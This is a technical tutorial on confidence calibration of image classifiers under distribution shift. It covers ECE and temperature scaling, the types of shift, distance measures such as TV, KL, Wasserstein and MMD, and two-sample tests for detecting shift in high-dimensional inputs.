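# Detecting and calibrating for distribution shift in high-dimensional inputs

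## High-dimensional inputs, confidence and calibration

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label with a confidence, its estimate of the probability that the label is right. Engineers use the confidence to decide whether to act on the label or pass the case to a person or another sensor, so labels given with 0.9 confidence should be right about nine times in ten. This agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. Developers can usually achieve it with a small correction after training, but the correction can fail under distribution shift, when the pictures the classifier receives in use differ from those used to fit the correction.

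In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues give the example of a ResNet, a common type of neural network for images, trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network correctly labeled a doormat in an ordinary ImageNet photograph with confidence 0.99. It labeled a doormat seen from a different viewpoint, in a picture from the test set ObjectNet, as "hanky" with confidence 0.91. A standard calibration step lowered the 0.91 to 0.85, which is still far too high for a wrong answer.

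Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, produced similar errors with computer graphics. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 kinds of object, most of them vehicles, and tested Inception-v3, another ImageNet network, on the images. The network was right 83% of the time on views like those in ordinary photographs. When the objects were placed in random positions and rotations, it labelled the median object correctly in only 3.09% of the images. In one unusual pose, it classified a fire truck as a fireboat with confidence 0.98. Many of the random poses put a vehicle upside down or far from the camera, so these results don't estimate how often a classifier fails on a road. The median confidence was 0.21 for wrong answers and 0.41 for right ones, so confidence carried some information about the errors. But a confidence threshold would still let through the minority of errors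 at 0.9 and above.

### From pixels to a confidence

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528. Images are high-dimensional inputs because a list of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions.

A classifier with *K* classes turns the input into *K* raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which may be of any size and sign. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

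$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, if three classes have logits 4, 2 and 1, their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the network predicts the first class with confidence 0.844.

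The softmax converts any set of logits into positive numbers that sum to one, but it does not ensure that predictions with a confidence of 0.844 are correct 84.4% of the time.

### Calibration and its measurement

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

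where $Y$ is the true label, $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, we expect 80 to be right. This is a different thing from accuracy. A classifier that is right on 70% of pictures and attaches 0.7 to every one of them satisfies the formula perfectly, though its confidence is useless for telling the good predictions from the bad.

The probability on the left of the formula is taken over a joint distribution of inputs and labels. If that distribution changes, the probability can change even if the network doesn't. Calibration is therefore a property of a network on a particular population of pictures, and it makes no sense to call a network calibrated without specifying that population.

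A finite sample rarely holds many predictions with exactly the same confidence. The usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), therefore groups them into *M* bins of equal width:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Take ten invented predictions and bins of width 0.25, of which the lower two stay empty:

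| Bin | Confidences | Right | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.70 | 4 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.76, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 | 3 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20. Doubling the bin width puts all ten predictions in one bin, from 0.5 to 1. Their average confidence is 0.70 and seven of them are right, so the ECE is zero. The classifier was underconfident in one range and overconfident in the other, and the two errors cancel in the wider bin. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) note more generally in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that a binned ECE of zero does not imply a calibrated model.

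Narrow bins have the opposite defect, because each holds few predictions. If a bin contains five predictions at 0.8 from a perfectly calibrated classifier, exactly four of them will be right only 41% of the time. Otherwise the bin shows a gap, and because the formula takes absolute values, gaps in opposite directions add up across bins instead of cancelling. The expected gap in this bin is about 0.13, compared with about 0.014 if it held 500 predictions.

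Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They generated outcomes from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a real network, and computed the ECE on samples of 200 with the customary 15 bins. Across a million repetitions, the ECE was systematically well above zero. Bins holding equal numbers of predictions gave less bias than bins of equal width. The bias can also change which calibration method looks best. For each of ten networks, they picked the best of three methods using the ordinary ECE, then again using a reference estimate from fitted curves. The two choices agreed for three of the networks.

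Better estimators exist, but Chatterjee and Barber give a limit that applies to all of them for the version of ECE that squares the gaps. If the model's predicted probabilities cover some interval around a value *c*, the worst-case error of any estimator's average is at least $c(1-c)/2$. At $c = 0.5$ that is 0.125, and more data do not reduce it. The worst case requires accuracy to change wildly with tiny changes in confidence, which rarely happens in real classifiers. When accuracy changes smoothly with confidence, Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, which compares predictions with neighbouring confidences and needs no bins, comes close to the true value. An ECE on a large test set is therefore a usable summary, but differences of a fraction of a percentage point on a few hundred images mean very little.

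The Brier score, which researchers often report beside the ECE, is the average squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. It needs no bins and uses the probabilities of all the classes, but it measures more than calibration. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score of this type is the sum of a calibration error and a second term for the uncertainty that remains once the prediction is known. A classifier may therefore have a better Brier score only because it separates the classes better.

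### Correcting the confidence after training

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were overconfident, with an ECE typically between 4% and 10%. They attribute this to the training objective, which penalises a low probability on the true label. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training keeps pushing the probabilities towards 1 because that is the only way left to reduce the penalty. Berta and colleagues report that later architectures only partly fix the problem.

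The usual remedy is a post-hoc calibrator, a function that turns the finished network's scores into corrected confidences. Developers need to fit it on a calibration set of labelled examples that they kept out of training, because the network is right on nearly all of its training images and its high confidence there would look justified.

Temperature scaling is the most popular calibrator and has a single adjustable number, the temperature *T*. The developer runs the frozen network on the *n* calibration images, stores the logits $\mathbf{z}_i$ and true labels $y_i$, and looks for the *T* that minimises the average penalty

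$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\, \text{softmax}(\mathbf{z}_i / T)_{y_i}$$

Once *T* is fitted, temperature scaling divides each new logit vector by *T* before the softmax. The log loss is about 0.01 when the model gives the true label a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 when it gives the true label only 0.01. Raising the temperature reduces the large losses but slightly increases the many small ones.

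With *T* = 2, the earlier logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, and the probabilities are 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. Confidence drops from 0.844 to 0.629. The first class still has the highest probability because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so temperature scaling never changes a classifier's accuracy.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove several properties that practitioners had mostly assumed. A higher temperature always makes a prediction more uncertain. Finding the best temperature is a convex problem in 1/*T*, so any local minimum is also the global one. At the optimum, the average penalty on the calibration set equals the average penalty implied by the rescaled probabilities. If the network classifies every calibration image correctly, the optimal temperature is therefore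 zero and every later prediction has confidence 1. This is a real risk with a small calibration set, and Mattei and Loureiro mention a simple safeguard of forbidding temperatures below 1.

Isotonic regression assumes less about the shape of the correction. In its simplest form, it takes the confidence of each calibration prediction and a 1 or 0 for right or wrong, sorts the predictions by confidence, and finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. Suppose the confidences are 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The outcomes drop from 1 to 0 between the second and third predictions, so the method replaces both with their average. The fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and a new prediction at 0.70 gets a corrected confidence of 0.5. The method is unreliable with this little data, since five images are too few to justify raising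 a confidence of 0.85 to 1. With many classes, a common version fits one such function per class and rescales the results to sum to one. This can change the predicted class, though some variants preserve accuracy.

For a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 5.48% before correction, 4.77% after isotonic regression and 1.86% after temperature scaling. On some text datasets, isotonic regression did slightly better than temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that replaces the single temperature with a full linear map of the logits, overfitted the calibration set and raised the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 16.53% to 25.49% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The exact ranking of the methods is uncertain, because the 152-layer ImageNet network is one of the seven on which Roelofs and colleagues found that the ECE selects a different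 method from their reference. However, binning is unlikely to explain a fall from 5.48% to 1.86% on 25,000 test images.

### What the calibration set has to resemble

All these results depend on a condition stated by Guo and colleagues, that the training, validation and test sets come from the same distribution. Their validation set is the calibration set. The source is the distribution that the training and calibration data come from, and the target is the distribution that inputs come from in use. If the two are the same, the calibration images are a fair sample of future images, and a correction that works on them will work on new images up to sampling error.

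*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) adds a second condition, that each image has one certain label. Where human annotators disagree, a temperature fitted to single labels leaves the network too confident. The effect for images was tiny, with a Brier score worse by 0.002 to 0.003 on a set with about 51 annotations per picture, so the first condition is the serious one for image classifiers.

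Strictly, the correction requires slightly less than identical source and target distributions. A standard calibrator receives only the network's logits, so two images with the same logits get the same corrected confidence, even if one is a typical photograph and the other shows the same object from an odd angle. The correction therefore carries over to the target if, among images with the same logits, the network is right as often on target images as on source images. Suppose that predictions with a corrected confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time on source images but 50% of the time on images taken from odd angles. The calibrator will still return 0.8 for both, and a larger calibration set from the source would only make its estimate of source accuracy more precise.

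The doormat fits this pattern. Its correction was fitted on ordinary photographs, where the network's confidence needed only a small reduction, so the network's confidence on the odd view was also reduced only slightly. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) observe in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that most researchers tested new calibration methods on images from the same distribution as the calibration set, so for a long time the published evaluations could not have revealed the problem.

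## What counts as a distribution shift and how its size is measured

Every picture that a classifier receives has a true label, even if nobody has written it down. The joint distribution $p(x, y)$ gives the probability of each combination of a picture $x$ and a label $y$, and a distribution shift is any difference between the source's joint distribution and the target's. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

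$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

The usual names for shifts say which factor changes and which stays the same.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of images $p(x)$ changes, but the probability of each label given the image, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. For example, a target with more doormats seen from odd angles is a covariate shift, as long as the images are clear enough to settle the label. In medicine, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes covariate shift to differences in scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) puts scanner changes in a separate category, because they alter how a patient's anatomy turns into an image. The distinction matters because a new scanner can also change $p(y \mid x)$. If it has a lower resolution, a faint smudge that meant healthy tissue on the old scanner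 may be a blurred tumour on the new one.

In a label shift, the share of each class $p(y)$ changes, but the distribution of images within each class stays the same. Suppose a certain appearance is nine times as common among melanomas as among harmless moles. At a family doctor's practice where 10% of the photographed spots are melanomas, a spot with this appearance has a 0.5 probability of being a melanoma. At a specialist clinic where 50% are melanomas, the probability is 0.9. A label shift therefore also changes $p(y \mid x)$, and a classifier calibrated at the practice would underestimate the probability of melanoma at the clinic.

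In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but $p(y \mid x)$ changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen when the definition of a class depends on a frame of reference. For example, if a hospital lowers the size at which its radiologists mark a lung nodule as suspicious, some scans that used to be labeled "clear" are now labeled "suspicious".

Real shifts often mix these types. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), critics have found pure covariate shift and pure label shift insufficient for common tasks. The type matters because the remedies differ. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) notes that methods that compensate for a change of scanner fail when the frequency of the disease has changed.

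### Familiar pictures in new proportions, and pictures the source never produces

A covariate shift can make a classifier miscalibrated even though the right label for each picture stays the same, because calibration only requires confidence to match average accuracy over the pictures that receive it. Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.8 to a group of source pictures. 80% of them show ordinary views, on which it is right 90% of the time, and 20% show odd angles, on which it is right 40% of the time. Its accuracy on the group is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, which matches its confidence. If half of the target pictures given confidence 0.8 show odd angles, the classifier's accuracy at that confidence falls to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

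In this example the source already contains odd angles, and the shift only makes them more common. The calibration set therefore holds some of them, and an engineer can give them more weight when fitting the correction. If the source had no odd angles, there would be none to reweight. The two cases differ in the source's support, which is the set of inputs whose every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reweights data by the density ratio, which requires assuming that the target gives no probability to any set of inputs that has probability zero under the source.

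Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift is not well defined outside the source's support. That definition compares the source's $p(y \mid x)$ with the target's at the same input $x$. If the source never produces $x$, its $p(y \mid x)$ there can take any value without changing the source distribution, so the comparison has no definite answer. Nobody can therefore check whether a shift to wholly new inputs is a covariate shift. One can only assume it, for example because people agree on what the new pictures show. Chen and Xia instead pair target inputs with nearby source inputs and compare the labels within each pair. This always gives a number, but the number depends on what counts as nearby.

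The boundary of the support is less useful in practice than in theory. A normal distribution gives some probability to every region of space, so any two have the same support, even if they are so far apart that their samples would almost never look alike. A calibration set of 5,000 images will almost certainly contain no example of a kind of image that the source produces once in a million, even though that kind is within the support.

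A shift is also different from a single odd input. A photograph ruined by lens flare is odd, but if the source produces such photographs at the same rate as before, no shift has occurred. If the share of night scenes rises from 1% to 50%, the distribution has shifted a great deal, even though the source already produced night scenes. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly*, a study of shift detection, that with only one target example the problem reduces to anomaly detection, the search for individual inputs that don't fit. All the measures below compare whole distributions.

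### Five measures of the distance between two distributions

Let $p$ be the distribution of source inputs and $q$ that of target inputs. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of inputs $A$:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \sup_A |p(A) - q(A)| = \frac{1}{2}\int |p(x) - q(x)|\,dx$$

The total variation (TV) distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. If odd angles make up 20% of the source and 50% of the target, and nothing else differs, the TV distance is 0.3.

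TV determines the best possible accuracy of a domain classifier, a second classifier that guesses whether an input comes from the source or the target. With equal numbers of both, the best strategy is to guess whichever distribution gives the input the higher density, and its accuracy is $(1 + \text{TV})/2$. In the example, this strategy guesses "target" for every odd angle and "source" for everything else, and is right 65% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues train a domain classifier on half of the data and measure its accuracy on the other half. Since a trained classifier may miss the best strategy, its true accuracy gives only a lower limit on the TV.

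The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) is the average, over target inputs, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \int q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx$$

For the odd angles, the KL divergence is 0.22 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.19, so KL is not symmetric, as a distance would be. It is infinite if the target puts any probability where the source has none.

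TV and KL depend only on how the densities compare at each input, not on how far apart the inputs are. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates this with points spread evenly along a vertical line in the plane and a copy of that line moved sideways by $\theta$. The TV is 1 and the KL is infinite for any nonzero $\theta$, however small. The same can happen with images. If the corner pixel has brightness 0 in every source image and a new camera always gives it brightness 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, the TV is 1 and a domain classifier can reach 100% accuracy, though no person could see the difference.

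The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far the probability has to travel. Imagine pairing source inputs with target inputs, in proportion to their probabilities, so that the average distance within a pair is as small as possible:

$$W(p, q) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x, x') \sim \gamma}\, \|x - x'\|$$

Here $\gamma$ ranges over all the ways of pairing the two distributions. $W$ equals $\theta$ for the displaced line and one brightness level for the corner pixel.

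The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2h^2}$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. As *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) writes it,

$$\text{MMD}^2(p, q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(X, X') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X, Y) + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y, Y')$$

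where $X$ and $X'$ are independent source inputs and $Y$ and $Y'$ independent target inputs. The MMD is large if inputs from the same distribution resemble each other more than they resemble inputs from the other. The bandwidth $h$ fixes what counts as close, and practitioners usually set it to the median distance between the inputs in the pooled sample.

Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, show that TV, Wasserstein distance and MMD belong to one family. Each is the largest gap that some function $f$ can show between its average on the source and its average on the target:

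$$\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big|\mathbb{E}_p f(X) - \mathbb{E}_q f(Y)\big|$$

The measures differ in the set $\mathcal{F}$ of permitted functions. For TV, $f$ may be any function with values between 0 and 1. (Sriperumbudur and colleagues allow values from −1 to 1, which doubles the TV.) For the Wasserstein distance, $f$ may change by at most one unit per unit of distance. For MMD, the kernel determines how smooth $f$ has to be.

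The smoother the functions, the easier it is to estimate the measure from samples. Estimating TV directly fails for images, because two samples of photographs almost never share an identical picture, so the TV between the samples is 1 even if both come from the same distribution. For the Wasserstein distance, Sriperumbudur and colleagues give a bound on the estimation error that shrinks as $m^{-1/d}$ with $m$ samples in $d$ dimensions. At $d$ = 3,072, halving the bound takes $2^{3072}$ times as many images. The error of the MMD shrinks as $m^{-1/2}$ in any dimension, so halving it takes only four times as many. This is a large part of why MMD is popular for testing whether a shift has occurred. The Wasserstein distance may be easier to estimate for real images than the bound suggests, because they fill only a small part of pixel space. However, Chen and Xia report that the standard estimate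 of a closely related distance is too high in high dimensions, and they had to construct a corrected one.

### How many small changes add up

High dimension has a second consequence, which concerns the distributions themselves and not their estimation. Suppose that an input is a list of $d$ independent numbers, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, and that the target adds 0.05 to every number. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, give the exact TV for two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and means that differ by a vector $\Delta$:

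$$\text{TV} = P\left(|Z| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. For independent coordinates, the square root is $0.05\sqrt{d}$. The other measures also have exact formulas in this case, and the results for one coordinate and for the 3,072 of a small colour image are as follows:

| Measure | 1 coordinate | 3,072 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
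| Total variation | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy of the best domain classifier | 51% | 92% |
| KL divergence | 0.00125 | 3.84 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.05 | 2.77 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel with median bandwidth | 0.022 | 0.028 |

A shift of 0.05 in each coordinate is barely noticeable in one dimension, but in 3,072 dimensions it leaves the two distributions with little overlap. The shift raises the sum of an input's coordinates by 0.05 × 3,072 = 153.6, while the random variation of the sum has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{3072}$ = 55.4. This happens because the small shifts all add in the same direction, while the random variations largely cancel.

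The shift looks smaller when measured by the Wasserstein distance or the MMD. The Wasserstein distance is 2.77, compared with a typical distance of 78 between two source inputs, and the MMD has barely changed. This does not contradict the other results, because both measures depend on distance and the inputs have moved only a little. An MMD of 0.028 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the values that two samples from the source alone would produce.

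The example again shows that a distribution can shift without making individual inputs look unusual. The squared distance from the source mean averages 3,072 for source inputs, with a standard deviation of 78, and 3,080 for target inputs. An anomaly detector that looks for inputs far from the mean would therefore find almost nothing unusual. A classifier needs the direction of the shift to reach 92% accuracy, and learning that direction takes data. A simple classifier that compares the two sample means would reach roughly 68% with 100 inputs from each distribution and 85% with 1,000.

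Real pixels are far from independent, which lowers the TV. Rabanser and colleagues found that 32 directions in pixel space account for roughly 80% of the variance of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 3,072 numbers each. If every pair of coordinates had correlation 0.5, the formula would give a TV of 0.03 instead of 0.83. Even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce it to 0.19. Adding 0.05 to every coordinate makes the whole picture slightly brighter, and correlated pictures already vary a great deal in overall brightness, so the change is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

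Correlation can also make a shift easier to see. If the target adds 0.05 to half the coordinates and subtracts 0.05 from the other half, the TV at correlation 0.5 is 0.95, because pictures with correlated pixels rarely vary in that way. The pixel changes are the same size in both cases, and only the direction of the shift differs. The figure of 0.83 therefore applies to independent pixels and is not an estimate for photographs. In photographs too, changes too small to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large shift.

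### Why engineers measure shifts on a representation

The Wasserstein distance and the Gaussian kernel are both computed from distances between pairs of inputs. For images, the obvious choice is the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which is a poor guide to what the images show. Suppose a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, shows a small bird against a fence of vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide. Moving the picture one pixel sideways swaps black and white in nearly every pixel, so the distance between the original and the shifted copy is more than 31. If the bird covers 25 pixels, replacing it with a mouse in the same place changes only those pixels, so the distance is at most 5. By this measure, the bird picture is much closer to the mouse picture than to the shifted copy.

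Stripes are an extreme case of a general problem. *Minimum-Distortion Embedding* (2021) calls Euclidean distance a poor measure between images overall, because two images that are far apart in pixel values may still be shifted or rotated versions of the same thing. It calls the measure adequate at short range, since images with close pixel values are surely similar.

Engineers therefore usually compute a representation of each input, a shorter vector such as a network's internal features or its class probabilities, and measure the shift between representations. Training a network to recognise objects makes its features less sensitive to an object's position. LPIPS, a widely used distance, is based on the Euclidean distance between the features of a trained network. When *Cross-Domain Cascaded Deep Feature Translation* (2019) used LPIPS to search a set of giraffe photographs for the nearest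 matches to a zebra picture, the matches differed from it in scale and position. This is weak evidence that LPIPS is less sensitive to such differences, because the set may have contained no giraffe in the same position, but pixel distance would have penalised them heavily. A representation also has far fewer dimensions than the image, which makes every measure easier to estimate.

Different inputs can have the same representation, so measuring shift on the representation can miss part of it. Devroye and colleagues note that applying a function to both distributions never increases the TV between them, and leaves it unchanged if the function is invertible. A function that reduces the number of coordinates is usually not invertible, so some of the shift may be lost. How much is lost depends on the representation. In the example with 3,072 independent coordinates, suppose the representation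 is the average of all coordinates. A shift of +0.05 in every coordinate then keeps its full TV of 0.83. A shift of +0.05 in half the coordinates and −0.05 in the other half also has a TV of 0.83 on the full input, but it leaves the distribution of the average unchanged, so the TV of the representation is zero.

Rabanser and colleagues grant that one can easily construct shifts that a given representation misses, but they suspect that such shifts are exceedingly rare unless an attacker designs them. For calibration, the concern is that a measure of shift may miss the inputs on which a network is confidently wrong. For example, if the network gives odd views of doormats the same class probabilities as ordinary photographs of handkerchiefs, a measure computed on those probabilities can't tell the two apart.

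### The size of a shift and the damage it does

None of these numbers alone is enough to predict how much accuracy or calibration will suffer. The corner pixel gives the largest possible TV and an infinite KL, yet it would hardly affect any reasonable classifier. Similarly, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that, for classifiers of tabular data, alarms based only on the input distribution also go off for harmless changes.

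Chen and Xia use the size of a shift to set an upper limit on a model's error on target data. The limit consists of the source error, a term for covariate shift and a term for concept shift. They multiply the covariate term by a constant that measures how sharply the model's output can change with its input. For a deep network on raw pixels, that constant can be so large that the limit is uninformative, and estimating the concept term requires labelled target data.

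Calibration can also collapse when every measure of the shift is zero. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) study language models that grade answers. They prove that two targets can have the same distribution of scores and the same accuracy while one has a calibration error of 0 and the other of 0.5. For example, suppose half of a classifier's predictions have confidence 0.25 and half have confidence 0.75. These are right 25% and 75% of the time on one target, but a concept shift has reversed the two rates on the other. Both targets contain the same pictures, and accuracy is 50% on both. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without any assumption about how labels depend on inputs, no method that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee calibration. For some pair of targets that look identical without labels, every such method has a calibration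 error of at least 0.25 on one of them.

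## Detecting a shift from a batch of unlabelled inputs

Unlabelled data can show that a classifier's inputs have changed, but they cannot guarantee that the classifier is still calibrated. To detect a change, engineers compare a batch of recent target images with source images held out of training. They apply a two-sample test, whose null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. The test gives a statistic that tends to be large when the distributions differ, and a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a significance level $\alpha$, commonly 0.05, the engineers treat the batch as shifted. At a level of 0.05, about one unshifted batch in 20 causes a false alarm. The power of the test is the probability of an alarm when a shift has occurred.

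Rabanser and colleagues studied a procedure in which engineers compute a representation of every image, run one or more two-sample tests on the representations, and combine the results so that the overall false-alarm rate stays at $\alpha$. The engineers have to fit the function that computes the representations on a third set of images, usually the training set. If they fitted it on the source sample, that sample could look different from any new batch even without a shift, for the same reason that a network is more confident on its training images.

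The classifier's own softmax output is a convenient representation because it needs no extra computation. The idea comes from earlier work on label shift, where it has been proved to work under certain conditions. If the distribution of images within each class stays the same, the frequency of each predicted class depends only on the class shares and the confusion matrix, which records how often each true class receives each predicted label. If that matrix is invertible, any change in the class shares changes the frequencies of the predictions, so testing the predictions is enough to detect the shift. There is no such guarantee for other shifts, so whether the method works on them has to be tested experimentally.

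### Three ways to test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of single numbers. For every value $z$, it takes the share of each sample that lies at or below $z$, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

$$Z = \sup_z |F_p(z) - F_q(z)|$$

With 10,000 source images and 100 target images, a gap above about 0.14 is significant at the 0.05 level. A softmax output over ten classes has ten numbers, so it needs ten tests. If these were independent, an unshifted batch would cause at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false alarm rate to at most $\alpha$ by comparing the smallest of the $K$ p-values with $\alpha/K$, here 0.005, which raises the required gap to about 0.17. The correction is valid however the tests depend on each other, but is stricter than necessary when they are strongly correlated.

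The Bonferroni correction reduces sensitivity surprisingly little in high dimensions. Testing all 3,072 numbers of a small colour image lowers the p-value threshold to 0.000016, but the required gap only rises to about 0.24. The larger weakness of separate tests is that they can't detect a change in how the numbers relate to each other. If two pixels that used to be equal become independent but each keeps its own distribution, every KS test still compares two identical distributions.

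The MMD, the kernel-based distance defined earlier, compares the whole vectors at once. Engineers usually get its p-value from a permutation test:

1. Compute the MMD between the source sample and the target batch.
2. Pool all the inputs, shuffle them, and split the pool into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the MMD between these two groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose MMD is at least as large as the original one.

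If no shift has occurred, the original split is another random split, so its MMD should be typical of the random splits. The permutation test therefore controls false alarms without a formula for the distribution of the MMD. However, it takes a lot of computation because the kernel compares every pair of inputs. A pool of 2,000 images has about 2 million pairs and a pool of 20,000 has about 200 million, so Rabanser and colleagues ran the MMD on at most 1,000 target images.

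The third approach counts how many held-out inputs a domain classifier labels correctly. Without a shift, the classifier has a 50% chance of being right on each input, so the count follows a binomial distribution. With 100 held-out inputs, the result is significant at the 0.05 level if the classifier labels at least 61 correctly, and with ten the threshold is nine. Small batches therefore make a shift harder to detect, because they leave few images for training the classifier and require very high accuracy on the rest.

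### Why power falls with dimension

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) argues that tests based on MMD don't necessarily work well on high-dimensional data, even though the error in estimating an MMD shrinks at the same rate in any dimension. Many people had inferred from this rate that the tests would work well, which the paper attributes to confusing estimating a quantity with testing whether it is zero. If the true MMD gets smaller as the dimension grows, even a small estimation error may be too large for a test to distinguish the MMD from zero.

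Published simulations had disagreed on whether power falls as the dimension grows, and Reddi and colleagues attribute this to differences in the simulated shifts. Suppose the source is a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions with mean 0 and independent coordinates of variance 1. The target's mean could be (1, 0, …, 0) or (1, 1, …, 1). In the second case, every added dimension brings new evidence of the shift, which makes it easier to detect. Reddi and colleagues call a simulated shift a fair alternative if the KL divergence between the two distributions stays constant as the dimension grows. The mean (1, 0, …, 0) is fair, with a KL divergence of 0.5 in any dimension, whereas the mean (1, 1, …, 1) has a KL divergence of $d/2$.

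With the fair alternative, which keeps the KL divergence the same as the dimension $d$ grows, the MMD test lost power at every kernel bandwidth tested. According to the paper's formulas, this happens because the squared MMD shrinks as $d$ grows. It shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/d$ when the bandwidth is close to the median distance between inputs, and exponentially when the bandwidth is much smaller.

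A calculation for $d$ = 3,072 shows the size of the effect. Take $n$ inputs from each distribution and use the squared distance between the two sample means as the test statistic. In each coordinate, the difference between the sample means has a random error with variance $2/n$. Over all coordinates, these errors add $2d/n$ to the squared distance on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}/n$. A mean shift of length 1 adds 1. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires the statistic to exceed its average under the null hypothesis by 1.645 standard deviations, and 90% power requires another 1.28, so

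$$1 = 2.93\,\frac{\sqrt{8d}}{n}, \qquad n = 2.93\sqrt{8 \times 3072} \approx 460$$

If the engineers know the direction of the shift, they can project every input onto it and compare the average projection in each sample. The difference between these averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, which gives $n = 2 \times 2.93^2 \approx 17$ in any dimension. The test therefore needs about 27 times as many inputs when the direction is unknown. Both figures assume that the source sample and the batch are the same size. If the source sample is much larger, half as many target inputs are enough.

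Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, give the general formula behind the 460. A fuller version, which includes the extra randomness that the shift causes, gives about 475. They prove that, in the limit of high dimension, an MMD test with a Gaussian kernel has the same power against a mean shift as this test, which is designed for means. They also prove that for independent coordinates of equal variance, no test has higher power against the least favourable direction. The test therefore needs 460 inputs because the direction of the shift is unknown, and a cleverer statistic would not reduce that number for all directions at once.

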